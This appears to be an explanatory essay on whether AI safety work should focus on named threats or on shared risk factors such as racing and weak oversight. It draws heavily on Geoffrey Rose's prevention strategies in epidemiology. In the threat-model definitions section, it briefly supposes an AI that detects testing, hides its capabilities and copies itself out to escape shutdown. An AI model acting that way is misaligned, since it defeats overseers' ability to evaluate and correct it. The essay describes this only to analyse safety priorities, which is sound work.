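# Should AI safety work target specific threats or shared risk factors?

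## What is the choice between named threats and shared risk factors?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. The people who do and fund this work can focus on named threats, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Or they can focus on shared risk factors, which are conditions that make many threats worse at once, such as competition between AI companies and a lack of outside checks on them. Money and skilled staff are scarce, so doing more of one usually means doing less of the other.

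Researchers at Active Site studied one specific threat, that language models could help beginners make a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a working lab for 39 four-hour sessions, to do tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, while the others had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. This gives no sign that the models helped with the whole job, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The margin of error runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The result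 also covers only mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best.

Another problem is that a developer in a hurry to beat a rival can save time by skipping a safety test. Developers can't save time this way if they all have to pass the test and an outsider runs it. In September 2026, twenty American organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits of advanced models. The letter is on the site of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group (ARI, 2026). The Massachusetts Senate has already passed a similar provision. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that it would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but that in early December the two chambers were still negotiating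 and the House version had no such clause.

The campaigners do not need to know whether a virus or a cyberattack is more dangerous, and the biologists can design a good trial without asking why a company might ignore it.

### The basic terms

A *threat scenario* is a named way in which AI could cause catastrophe, with an actor, a route and an outcome. For example, a terrorist could use a model to make and release a pathogen that kills millions of people, or a model could escape its developer's control and disable the power grids of several countries. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as an indication of catastrophic scale. AI developers use similar language in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards.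 In one framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), threat scenarios "describe how different threat actors might achieve a catastrophic outcome". Dangers that build up slowly, with no clear actor, are hard to describe as threat scenarios.

A *threat model* is a threat scenario broken into steps that someone can test or block. Chin describes the biological case as a hazard (a model with dangerous knowledge), an event (the release of a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Many smaller steps lie between the hazard and the event, and the Active Site trial tested a few of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. A threat model for loss of control might begin with an AI system that can tell when its developers are testing it. The system then hides what it can do and copies itself to outside computers, and nobody can shut it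 down.

Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it suggests a hostile person, and some AI risks don't involve one. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a meaning in computer security. Below, "threat model" covers both terms, and the actor may be an AI system.

A *shared risk factor* is a condition that makes several threat scenarios more likely without being a catastrophe itself. The two that come up most are *racing* and weak *oversight*. Racing is competition between AI developers or states that rewards speed over precaution. Oversight is weak when AI companies, outside testers and governments place too few checks on AI systems and their developers. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such conditions "risk amplifiers" and argue that they make every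 category of AI risk more likely and more severe.

The idea of a risk factor is older than its use in AI. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019), which is about risks of suffering on a vast scale, borrowed it from disaster planning. One of its examples is inadequate governance, which does not cause a particular disaster but can hinder the response. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to human survival in *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor*, which draws on Ord, also describes the opposite, a "security factor", which lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.

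In health research, a "risk factor" can be anything that predicts an illness or, more strictly, something that causes it. Our World in Data, a research publication, illustrates the difference with coffee. Heavy coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, but only because more of them smoke, so taking away their coffee wouldn't prevent any of those cancers. Shared risk factors, as defined above, have to be causes. If racing merely tended to occur in the same years as dangerous models, and did nothing to make them more dangerous, slowing the race wouldn't make the models safer.

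*Targeted work* addresses one threat scenario or a short list of them. The Active Site trial is an example, and so is a filter that stops a model from answering questions about how to make a pathogen more contagious. *Broad work* aims to reduce a shared risk factor or to strengthen society's general ability to withstand harm. The Massachusetts provision is meant to reduce a shared risk factor. Emergency food stocks and backup power strengthen society's general ability to withstand harm, because they would help after almost any large disaster.

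A single bill can combine both approaches. In October 2026 Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would reportedly let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That power is targeted, since even a grave danger would not trigger it if it was missing from the list. The draft also provides for independent evaluators to examine developers at regular intervals, which is closer to broad work. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model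 harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's main American rival, OpenAI, had asked Congress for mostly broad measures: mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

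The choice between named threats and shared risk factors differs from the choice between present and future harms. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), for instance, separates "proximate" safety, which covers near-term harms such as disinformation and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers slower problems such as the concentration of power. A group that fights one kind of election fraud is doing targeted work on a present harm, while one that strengthens a regulator may be doing broad work against both present and future harms.

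### Work that is hard to class

A lot of safety work falls near the line between targeted and broad. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, and the work against them is no easier to categorize. One way to classify a piece of work is to imagine that only one threat scenario remained. The work is targeted if there is some scenario for which it would keep nearly all its value, and broad if it would lose much of its value whichever scenario remained.

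*Alignment research*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is the hardest work to classify. The *Code of Practice* names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists misalignment separately, as a *source* of risk, which makes it look like a shared risk factor. Grey and Segerie instead treat misalignment as a category of risk. By the test above, alignment research is targeted work, because it would keep most of its value if loss of control were the only danger left. It may also reduce other risks, since a well-aligned model might refuse to help a terrorist, but a model that faithfully serves its user could help one. Classifying alignment as broad work would substantially change the totals for how the field now divides its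 money.

*Model security* means protecting a model from theft, especially theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. It counts as broad because it helps against several threats. A thief with the weights could strip out the safeguards and use the model for a bioweapon or a cyberattack, and a rival state could use them to catch up in the race. The same defences help against a model that tries to copy itself out. Chin likewise lists model security as a measure against deliberate misuse in general. A filter on biology questions is targeted, even though it also protects the model in a loose sense, because it would be nearly useless against other threats.

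*Incident reporting* is also broad, whereas a scheme that collected only reports of biological misuse would be targeted. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to telling the authorities within two days if their model's involvement has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain breaches of fundamental rights. Because these deadlines depend on the harm, a company has to report even an accident that fits no scenario written down in advance. The Code's drafters also wanted companies to keep records in advance, because relevant information is often lost or overwritten before anyone notices a problem. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include reporting duties, according to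 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.

The same test can be part of both targeted and broad work. Evaluating a model's skill at virology is targeted, while a law requiring every developer to undergo such evaluations is broad, because lawmakers can use the same legal process for the next danger.

### The medical version, and two ways to state a risk

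Epidemiologists have argued over a similar choice since the 1980s. Under a *high-risk strategy*, doctors find and treat the people most likely to fall ill, for example by giving drugs to patients with very high blood pressure. Under a *population strategy*, health authorities lower everyone's exposure to a cause of disease, for example by getting food companies to put less salt in bread. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a small reduction in risk across everyone can prevent more illness than intensive treatment of a few. Broad AI safety work resembles the population strategy. Targeted work resembles the high-risk strategy, except that it singles out events rather than people.

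The medical argument uses some measures that are easy to confuse. *Incidence* is the rate at which new cases arise in a population over a period. In an invented example, researchers follow 10,000 people with high blood pressure and 10,000 with normal blood pressure for ten years. Strokes occur in 400 people with high blood pressure and 200 of the others, so the ten-year incidence is 4% in the first group and 2% in the second. *Absolute risk* is a person's chance of a stroke over the period, here 4% or 2%. *Relative risk* is the first group's absolute risk divided by the second's. Here it is 2, meaning that people with high blood pressure are twice as likely to have a stroke.

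If a much rarer disease has four cases in one group and two in the other, the relative risk is still 2. But a treatment that removed all the extra risk would prevent 200 strokes in the first example and two cases of the rare disease in the second. Our World in Data explains that risk ratios and risk differences are separate measures that readers have to interpret differently.

AI research reports both relative and absolute improvements. In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without. That is a relative improvement of about 25% and an absolute one of about 13.5 percentage points, and it could plausibly be due to chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems solved on a computer.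 You can't tell from the ratio alone how accurate the novices became, because a rise from 1% to about 4% would produce it, and so would a rise from 20% to about 83%. Neither study measures the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to make a weapon and what else stands in their way.

### What would count as an answer

Let *total risk* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe over some period, by any route, including routes that nobody has thought to name, with larger catastrophes counting for more. The question is then which use of the next unit of money or staff lowers total risk more. It is a question about absolute risk. Halving a threat that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening removes 0.05 percentage points. If total risk is 10%, trimming it by a hundredth removes 0.1 points, which is twice as much. Start the threat at one in 100 instead and halving it removes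 0.5 points, so the comparison comes out the other way. (These numbers are invented too.)

The good that additional work would do matters as much as the total good done by each kind of work. The first team to test whether models can help people work with pathogens may learn a great deal, while a twentieth may mostly repeat what the others did. A twentieth group lobbying for audits may likewise add little. Showing that past work of one kind did a lot of good therefore does not settle where new money should go.

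It also doesn't help much to ask what share of the danger comes from racing and what share from bioweapons. Our World in Data (2023) explains that deaths from different health risks can't be added up, because several causes can contribute to one death and they can interact. A catastrophe could likewise involve both a company that skipped a test to beat a competitor and a terrorist who then used its model. A rule against skipping tests might have prevented it, and so might a good filter on biology questions. Each would deserve full credit, so the shares could add up to more than 100%. The two kinds of work can also depend on each other. A legal duty to test for dangerous biology does little good until somebody has designed a test that works, and developers may ignore that test if nothing requires them to use it. So the value of more work on one side depends partly on how much has already been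 done on the other.

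## What did Geoffrey Rose argue about prevention?

Geoffrey Rose was an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, best known for his work on heart disease. In 1981, he wrote about the choice between the high-risk strategy and the population strategy in the *British Medical Journal*, drawing on attempts to prevent heart disease. A lecture he gave in Vancouver in 1984 became his best-known paper, *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), and he later expanded the argument into a book, *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* (1992).

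### The causes of cases and the causes of incidence

Rose often asked medical students a question he had first heard from a colleague, Roy Acheson: "Why did this patient get this disease at this time?" He thought it was an excellent place for a doctor to start, but the answer may not explain why a disease is common in one country and rare in another.

Rose's main example compares the blood pressure of middle-aged Kenyan nomads and London civil servants, all men. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each group, and Rose thought the reasons might well be the same in both, mostly genes and to a lesser extent habits and surroundings. A researcher could explain all of that variation and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. The whole range of readings was higher in London, so the cause had to be something that acted on the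 whole population.

Rose distinguished the *causes of cases*, which make one person in a population ill rather than another, from the *causes of incidence*, which make a disease common or rare in the population as a whole. The two can be quite different. Cholesterol levels in East Finland, where heart disease was very common, barely overlapped with those in Japan, where it was rare. A Finn whose cholesterol was low for Finland could have had a high level by Japanese standards. A Finnish laboratory would have called his level normal, because laboratories define "normal" by what is common locally.

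Comparing people within one population can't reveal a cause that they all share. Suppose everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would find no difference in their smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In a sense they would be right, since only inherited susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. Rose gave a real example from drinking water. He could see no link within Scotland between soft water and deaths from heart and circulatory disease, because all the water there is soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, towns with softer water tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match).

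Even when exposure varies, a powerful cause can predict poorly who will fall ill. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reports that age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants. The figure was low because most smokers never die of lung cancer, yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

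The two kinds of cause can also lead to different remedies. Marmot imagines villages with dirty water. A study of why only some children in a village fall ill might find that the healthy families boil their water, and doctors would then advise everyone to boil it. A comparison between villages would point to the water supply, and the remedy would be to build a clean one.

### Where the cases come from

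Rose's other main argument is arithmetical. He made it using figures on Down's syndrome, which is much more common among babies of older mothers.

| Mother's age | Share of all cases | Share of all births | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 34.6 |

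Take 100,000 births. Mothers under 30 have 78,000 of them, and at 0.7 per 1,000 that makes about 55 cases. Mothers of 40 and over have 1,000 births and about 14 cases. The older mothers' risk is roughly 20 times as high, but the younger mothers have 78 times as many babies, so they have about four times as many cases. (Rose's table also gives an overall rate of 1.5 per 1,000, which doesn't fit its own rows. They work out at about 1.1.)

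Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, and he thought this was common. NextGenU, an online course provider, gives the example that people with slightly raised blood pressure have more heart attacks and strokes in total than the minority with very high blood pressure.

The table shows where the cases occur, but not how to prevent them. For example, it doesn't show how to lower a 25-year-old mother's risk, which is already close to the minimum. A population strategy works better than a high-risk strategy only if it can lower the small risks by enough, and later researchers have built models to work out when that happens.

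A high-risk strategy has a different problem, which is that it depends on predicting who will fall ill. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and signs of poor blood flow to the heart. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, against 4% of all the men. But nearly four in five of these men had no heart attack, and the group accounted for only 12% of all the heart attacks.

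Rose found that heart disease was by far the most common cause of death in Western countries even among men with few risk factors for it. He was one of these men, and before he learned this, he used to joke to his friends that he would be very surprised to die suddenly. He had even wondered which other disease was most likely to kill a man like him.

### The case for and against each strategy

Rose nevertheless saw strengths in the high-risk strategy. People listen to advice when they have a special reason to follow it. He and his colleagues screened about 20,000 male civil servants in London and picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk. They counselled a random half of these men, and Rose called the results excellent. Doctors are also more comfortable advising people who clearly need help. Counselling takes a lot of time, because telling people something once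 has little effect, so it makes sense to focus on those who need it most. If a treatment has side effects, the people at highest risk also have the most to gain in return.

One drawback is the cost of finding these people. Heart disease begins to develop early in life, so screening for high cholesterol might have to start at about age ten, and doctors would have to repeat it because levels change. The people who turn up for screening are often those who need it least. Screening also finds many people with borderline results for whom doctors have no suitable treatment.

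Rose's deeper complaint was that the high-risk strategy leaves the causes of the disease in place, so every generation produces new patients. The costs can also grow as treatment is offered to more people, as with a British plan for weight-loss drugs. *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, a Trust the Evidence newsletter article about Rose's book, puts the plan's cost at around £650 million for 220,000 people over the first three years. If the health service offered the drugs to everyone with a body mass index above 35 and a related illness, 3.4 million people would qualify, at a cost of about £10 billion a year.

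A high-risk strategy also requires people to behave differently from everyone around them. Telling a man he is damaging his liver is unlikely to help if everyone at his workplace drinks heavily.

A population strategy tries to change what everyone does. Once not smoking is normal, doctors have less persuading to do, and once food companies have changed their recipes, customers can eat less salt without trying. Using data from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths due to blood pressure. He assumed that someone could bring about such a fall, and the evidence on that assumption, from trials and death records, came later.

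But most people would have stayed well anyway, at least for many years, so a measure that does a lot of good for a population "offers little to each participating individual", as Rose put it. He called this the *prevention paradox* and gave immunisation and seat belts as examples. A small benefit multiplied by millions of people is a large one, so the paradox isn't a logical contradiction. It can also apply to treatments that doctors give to individuals. Trust the Evidence cites an analysis of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, in people who did not yet have heart disease. The analysis found that statins prevented one death for every 138 people who took them for five years.

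The paradox makes it hard to keep people interested in prevention. People mostly act for quick and substantial rewards, and their health next year will be much the same whether or not they follow the advice. Many doctors who had set out to help their patients stop smoking lost heart when only 5 or 10% did. Rose wrote that "grateful patients are few in preventive medicine", since success means that nothing happens. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) argues that this gives prevention an "individualising pull", with money and political attention drifting towards the people at highest risk, regardless of where they would prevent the most harm.

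Rose thought social approval would motivate people better than the promise of health, but he admitted that attempts to change social norms had so far worked less well than older public health measures, which changed people's surroundings. The evidence for whole-community measures can still be thin. Trust the Evidence, which is sympathetic to Rose, says all the trials of such measures against weight gain are at risk of bias.

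### Removing a harm and adding a protection

A small harm can easily cancel a small benefit to each person. As a warning, Rose cited clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that the World Health Organization tested for preventing heart disease. It seems to have killed more people than it saved, although the rate of fatal complications was only about one in 1,000 a year.

The same drug can be good for patients and bad for a population. As a made-up example, suppose a drug halves the risk of dying from heart disease, but its side effects kill one user in 1,000 each year. Among 1,000 patients with a 2% yearly risk of dying from heart disease, it prevents ten deaths a year and causes one. Among 1,000 people with a 0.1% risk, it prevents half a death on average and still causes one. A trial may also be too small to detect such a rare side effect, even though the side effect can make a population-wide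 programme do more harm than good.

Rose therefore argued that the burden of proof should depend on how a preventive measure works. Health authorities can presume to some extent that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarettes, dirty air or a recent change in diet, is safe, because it returns people to a more natural state. Other measures, such as immunisation, drugs and jogging, leave the cause in place and add something meant to protect people from it. People promoting these measures must produce good evidence that they are safe.

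The rule applies to both strategies. Mass immunisation is a population measure that adds something, and persuading high-risk men to stop smoking is a measure from the high-risk strategy that removes something. *A conceptual framework for good preventive practices (or for quaternary prevention)* (2024) calls these two types of measure "additive" and "reductive". It notes that reductive measures often need laws that are hard to pass, but that they tend to last once they are in force.

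The hard part is deciding what counts as normal. Tobacco smoke is an easy case, but people who give up one food usually eat more of another, and nobody can presume the replacement is safe. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) criticises doctors for accepting Rose's arithmetic but forgetting his warnings. A programme that reaches everyone also exposes everyone to its side effects, including the anxiety of being treated as a patient.

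### Which comes first

Rose thought that the two strategies seldom compete, and that many diseases would need both for a long time. But he argued that finding and controlling the causes of incidence should always come first, because once a cause is gone, it no longer matters who was susceptible to it. He called the high-risk strategy "an interim expedient", needed only while those causes remained unknown or beyond control.

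The book went further, concluding in a passage Marmot quotes that "the primary determinants of disease are mainly economic and social", and that the remedies must be too. Elliott (2009) reviewed a later edition in *Rose's strategy of preventive medicine* and judged that its basic premise still held: most diseases and their causes vary by degree across a population, and mass diseases need population-wide solutions.

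Rose saw little competition between the two approaches, which is understandable because a doctor can treat high blood pressure while a government negotiates with food companies. But someone dividing a fixed budget between them has to choose, and Rose's ranking doesn't determine how much each should get. A cause may deserve priority in principle, but spending more on it may still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to change it.

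### Charlton's objections

Bruce Charlton, a British medical academic, published a critique of Rose's population strategy in 1995. UMass Boston's *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, a course page with students' notes, summarises it. Charlton called Rose's work a major contribution but saw no direct evidence that the causes of cases differ from the causes of incidence. He also objected to treating a population as if it were a patient. He argued that lowering many risk factors might improve a population's figures without necessarily affecting an individual's health, and that it would give governments a say in too much of people's lives.

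A year later Charlton (1996), in *The scope and nature of epidemiology*, explained his distrust of population studies. Averaging cancels out random errors but not systematic differences between people, and an average taken over very different people may describe none of them. A bigger study then gives a more precise answer that is still wrong. Charlton wanted epidemiologists to rely on laboratory and clinical science to establish causes, and he cited Rose's book as a proposal to base a national prevention programme entirely on epidemiology.

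This is a serious problem for some of Rose's examples. Scotland differs from southern England in more than its water, and Finland differs from Japan in more than its diet. Rose wrote that he *believed* dietary fat was the main reason some populations had more heart disease than others, and a comparison between countries can't establish that on its own. The distinction between the two kinds of cause still holds, because the imaginary country of smokers illustrates it without data. But Charlton's approach suggests that a biologist could discover that smoke causes cancer even in a country where everyone smoked, though comparing people within that country wouldn't reveal it.

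The claim about individuals is weaker. If a measure prevents 30 deaths, 30 people are alive who would have died, even if nobody can name them. Charlton can fairly say that each person, before the event, has little to gain. His worry about government is a political judgment that health statistics can't settle. Marmot would answer that personal advice can't address some causes. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that famines don't occur in well-functioning democracies, which no study of individual starving children could have revealed.

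The UMass Boston page describes a 2005 article by Buetow and Docherty, who argued that a focus on population health weakens the relationship between doctors and patients. The student who summarised it replied that they had misrepresented Rose's position, because he wanted both kinds of prevention.

### Is it fair to the people most at risk?

In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls a talk by an epidemiologist who admired Rose. Afterwards, the speaker complained that a friend had been fined for driving at "just over 80" on the motorway, and asked why the police didn't go after boy racers instead. The argument of his own talk applied to speeding too, since many drivers who each add a little danger can cause more deaths than a few reckless ones.

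John doesn't think such reactions are simply irrational. People have a moral reason to do as much good as possible and another to help those in most danger, and sometimes they can't do both. He also asks what an individual's risk is, and whether calculating it is like measuring blood pressure. The heart project shows why these questions are hard. A man with the usual risk factors belonged to a group in which about 7% had a heart attack within five years. If a test then showed signs of poor blood flow to his heart, his doctor knew more and could place him in a group with a rate of 22%, even though the test hadn't changed anything in his body.

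*Ex-ante contractualism* is a moral theory that gives weight to individual risk. Roughly, it judges a policy by whether anyone could reasonably object to it, given the chances they face beforehand. Someone facing near-certain death has a stronger objection to being passed over than any one of a million people who each face a tiny risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that the theory matches moral intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to fit to all of them.

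Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, defends Rose's side. He considers a case adapted from the philosopher Norman Daniels, in which doctors can either cure Alice, who will otherwise die, or vaccinate a million people who each have a five in a million chance of dying. Vaccination would prevent about five deaths. Kelleher agrees that Alice has a stronger claim to help than anyone else, but he denies that this settles whom the doctors should help. He imagines two automated firing squads, only one of which can be stopped. One will shoot a single prisoner, and the other will shoot one prisoner picked at random from 1,000. He sees no moral reason to stop the first over the second, even though its prisoner faces a far greater risk. If concentrated risk doesn't determine whom to help when one life is at stake on each side, it shouldn't do so when prevention would save more lives.

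Kelleher admits that he is relying largely on an intuition about an invented case, but he is somewhat reassured that rival theories reach the same verdict. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, for example, argue that the people who will die without the vaccine have claims as strong as Alice's, even though nobody yet knows who they are. Kelleher rejects that reasoning because it would make a claim depend on luck. If Alice had a 99% chance of dying and happened to survive, it would imply that she never had a claim to help.

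He also answers the suggestion that people with tiny risks should look after themselves, for example by exercising more. Some patients who now need rescue could also have looked after themselves earlier. And when each person would benefit only slightly, it can be rational not to bother, so a public measure may be necessary.

Kelleher's cases involve conflicts between groups of people, but Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, points out that the burdens and benefits of a population measure often fall on the same people. A seat belt, for example, both inconveniences and protects the driver. Thompson argues that a government can be justified in not adopting some measures if the typical person would lose more than they gained. The argument is weaker for immunisation, another of his examples, because a vaccinated person may also protect others.

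## When does each strategy prevent more cases?

How many cases a strategy prevents depends on how many would occur among the people it reaches and how far it can lower their risk. Rose's arithmetic shows that most cases can occur among the many people at small risk.

### The break-even rule

Suppose doctors rank everyone by risk and treat the top fraction, *q*. Without treatment, these people would produce a share *C*(*q*) of all cases. If treatment cuts their risk by a proportion *r*, the high-risk strategy prevents *r* × *C*(*q*) of all cases. A population measure that cuts everyone's risk by a proportion *s* prevents a share *s* of all cases. So the population measure prevents more when

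*s* > *r* × *C*(*q*)

In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, the 2% of men with the most warning signs had 12% of the heart attacks. A treatment that halved their risk would have prevented 6% of all the heart attacks, so lowering every man's risk by 7% would have prevented more. If the same 2% had suffered 80% of the heart attacks, every man's risk would have had to fall by more than 40% to prevent more than the treatment.

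### How steeply risk rises

The share *C*(*q*) depends on how quickly risk rises from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Hingorani and Hemingway (2011), in *How should we balance individual and population benefits of statins for preventing cardiovascular disease?*, describe the usual pattern for cholesterol and blood pressure. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and each step up multiplies the risk of heart disease by about the same amount, with no safe level at the bottom.

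This pattern is enough to calculate *C*(*q*). Let *x* be a person's level of the factor, measured in standard deviations above the average, and let risk be proportional to e^(*kx*). The number *k* is the steepness: each standard deviation multiplies risk by e^*k*. The number of cases at any level is the number of people there times their risk, which is proportional to

e^(−*x*²/2) × e^(*kx*) = e^(*k*²/2) × e^(−(*x* − *k*)²/2)

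The right-hand side is another bell curve of the same width, centred *k* standard deviations higher. In other words, the people who fall ill look like the general population shifted upwards by *k*. If doctors treat everyone above a cut-off *z*, the treated group's share of cases is

*C*(*q*) = 1 − Φ(*z* − *k*)

where Φ(*y*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *y*. To treat the top 10%, doctors set the cut-off at *z* = 1.28. The table shows the results for three values of *k*, with a treatment that halves risk.

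| Steepness (*k*) | Each standard deviation multiplies risk by | Share of cases in the top 10% | Cut in everyone's risk that prevents as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 28% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 59% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 12.2 | 89% | 44% |

In the first row, the two bell curves overlap so much that most people who fall ill had fairly ordinary readings. This is why cholesterol can cause heart disease and still be a poor predictor of who will get it, as Hingorani and Hemingway point out. Doctors can partly compensate by treating more people. Treating the top quarter instead of the top tenth raises the treated group's share of cases from 28% to 51% in the first row, but only from 89% to 97% in the last.

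How steeply risk rises makes almost no difference to how far a population measure must lower the factor to match the high-risk strategy. The table seems to show that a steep rise favours the high-risk strategy, but a population measure usually works by lowering the factor itself, and the same reduction cuts risk by more when risk rises steeply. If everyone's level falls by *d* standard deviations, everyone's risk falls by a proportion 1 − e^(−*kd*). To match the treatment in the three rows, a health authority would have to lower the factor by 0.22, 0.23 and 0.23 standard deviations.

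It matters a great deal, though, when it comes from something that predicts illness and that nobody can change, such as age. Over 95% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events happen after the age of 50, according to Hingorani and Hemingway. Knowing people's ages helps doctors find those at high risk, which raises *C*(*q*). It doesn't help a campaign against salt, because the campaign can't change anyone's age. This explains much of the disagreement between the published models.

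### Detection, uptake, cost and side effects

The table assumes that doctors can rank people perfectly and that everyone they select takes the treatment. We now relax these assumptions one at a time for the middle row, where treating the top tenth prevents 29% of cases.

The ranking is never perfect, partly because blood pressure and cholesterol vary from one reading to the next. Suppose the measured score has a correlation of 0.7 with the true score. The formula becomes 1 − Φ(*z* − 0.7*k*), and the people who score in the top tenth produce 41% of the cases instead of 59%. Treating them all prevents 20% of cases. If only half of them turn up for screening, this falls to 10%, and if half of those stop taking their tablets, it falls to 5%.

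Losses on this scale are realistic. Capewell (2008) argued in *Will screening individuals at high risk of cardiovascular events deliver large benefits?* that it would not. He wrote that even the best risk charts are only 60–70% accurate for an individual patient, and that fewer than half of patients keep taking statins or blood pressure drugs long term. About 5% can't tolerate statins, and about 10% can't tolerate blood pressure drugs. He also expected screening to miss more people in deprived areas, where disease is more common. The sums above may understate the loss because they don't account for differences between the people who drop out and the rest.

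Population measures fall short too. Food companies may ignore a voluntary limit on salt, and a tax may change people's habits less than its designers hoped. These failures reduce *s* and are hard to predict before anyone has tried the measure.

Taking cost into account means comparing cases prevented per pound. In an invented example, screening costs £20 a person and ten years of treatment costs £500 for each person treated. Screening everyone and treating a tenth of them therefore costs £70 a head. A population measure that costs £7 a head would be equally good value if it prevented a tenth as many cases. In the middle row, it would need to cut everyone's risk by only 2.9% to do so. But a health authority can pass a law only once, so a cheap measure may be excellent value and still leave most cases for other programmes to prevent.

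Capewell gives a range of £5,000 to £100,000 for each year of healthy life gained by treating people at high risk, and he says population measures typically cost much less and sometimes save money. Hingorani and Hemingway cite an estimate that England's planned health checks would have to screen 449 men, or 1,638 women, to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event. But statins were getting much cheaper. By 2011, a month of generic simvastatin cost less than £1.40, compared with £24.64 for a statin still under patent.

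When a drug is that cheap, finding the right people can cost more than treating them. Hingorani and Hemingway therefore suggested that doctors might offer statins to everyone above a certain age without screening, because age alone may predict heart attacks and strokes nearly as well as a full risk calculation. They called this a population approach, although it relies on a drug. *Strategies for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease Based on Risk Stratification* (Galper, Wang and Einstein, 2015) modelled a similar idea for American men aged 45 to 75 and women aged 55 to 75 who had no heart disease. In the model, giving all of them high-dose statins, and the men aspirin as well, beat every method of selecting patients. Compared with existing practice, it prevented 7.3 million heart attacks over 30 years and saved $238 billion.

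Rose used clofibrate to warn that a drug's side effects can outweigh its benefits for people at low risk. Suppose a treatment cuts risk by a proportion *r* but harms a share *h* of the people who take it, as badly as the disease would. Someone whose risk is *p* benefits on balance only if *p* is greater than *h*/*r*. If the treatment cuts risk by a quarter and harms one person in 200, only people whose risk is above 2% benefit on balance. Galper and colleagues found that women at low risk were more likely to suffer a side effect from high-dose statins than to avoid a heart attack. Treating everyone still gave better results overall in their model because most of the side effects were much milder than a heart attack.

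### Who is in the population

In Rose's day, doctors typically gave drugs to people whose cholesterol was above a set level. By 2006, guidelines told them to estimate each patient's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) used a survey of Canadians to work out how much difference this change made to deaths from heart disease among people aged 20 to 74.

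| Strategy | People it reaches | Deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cholesterol by 2% | Everyone | 5,160 |
| Statins for people with cholesterol above 6.2 millimoles per litre | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Statins for people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

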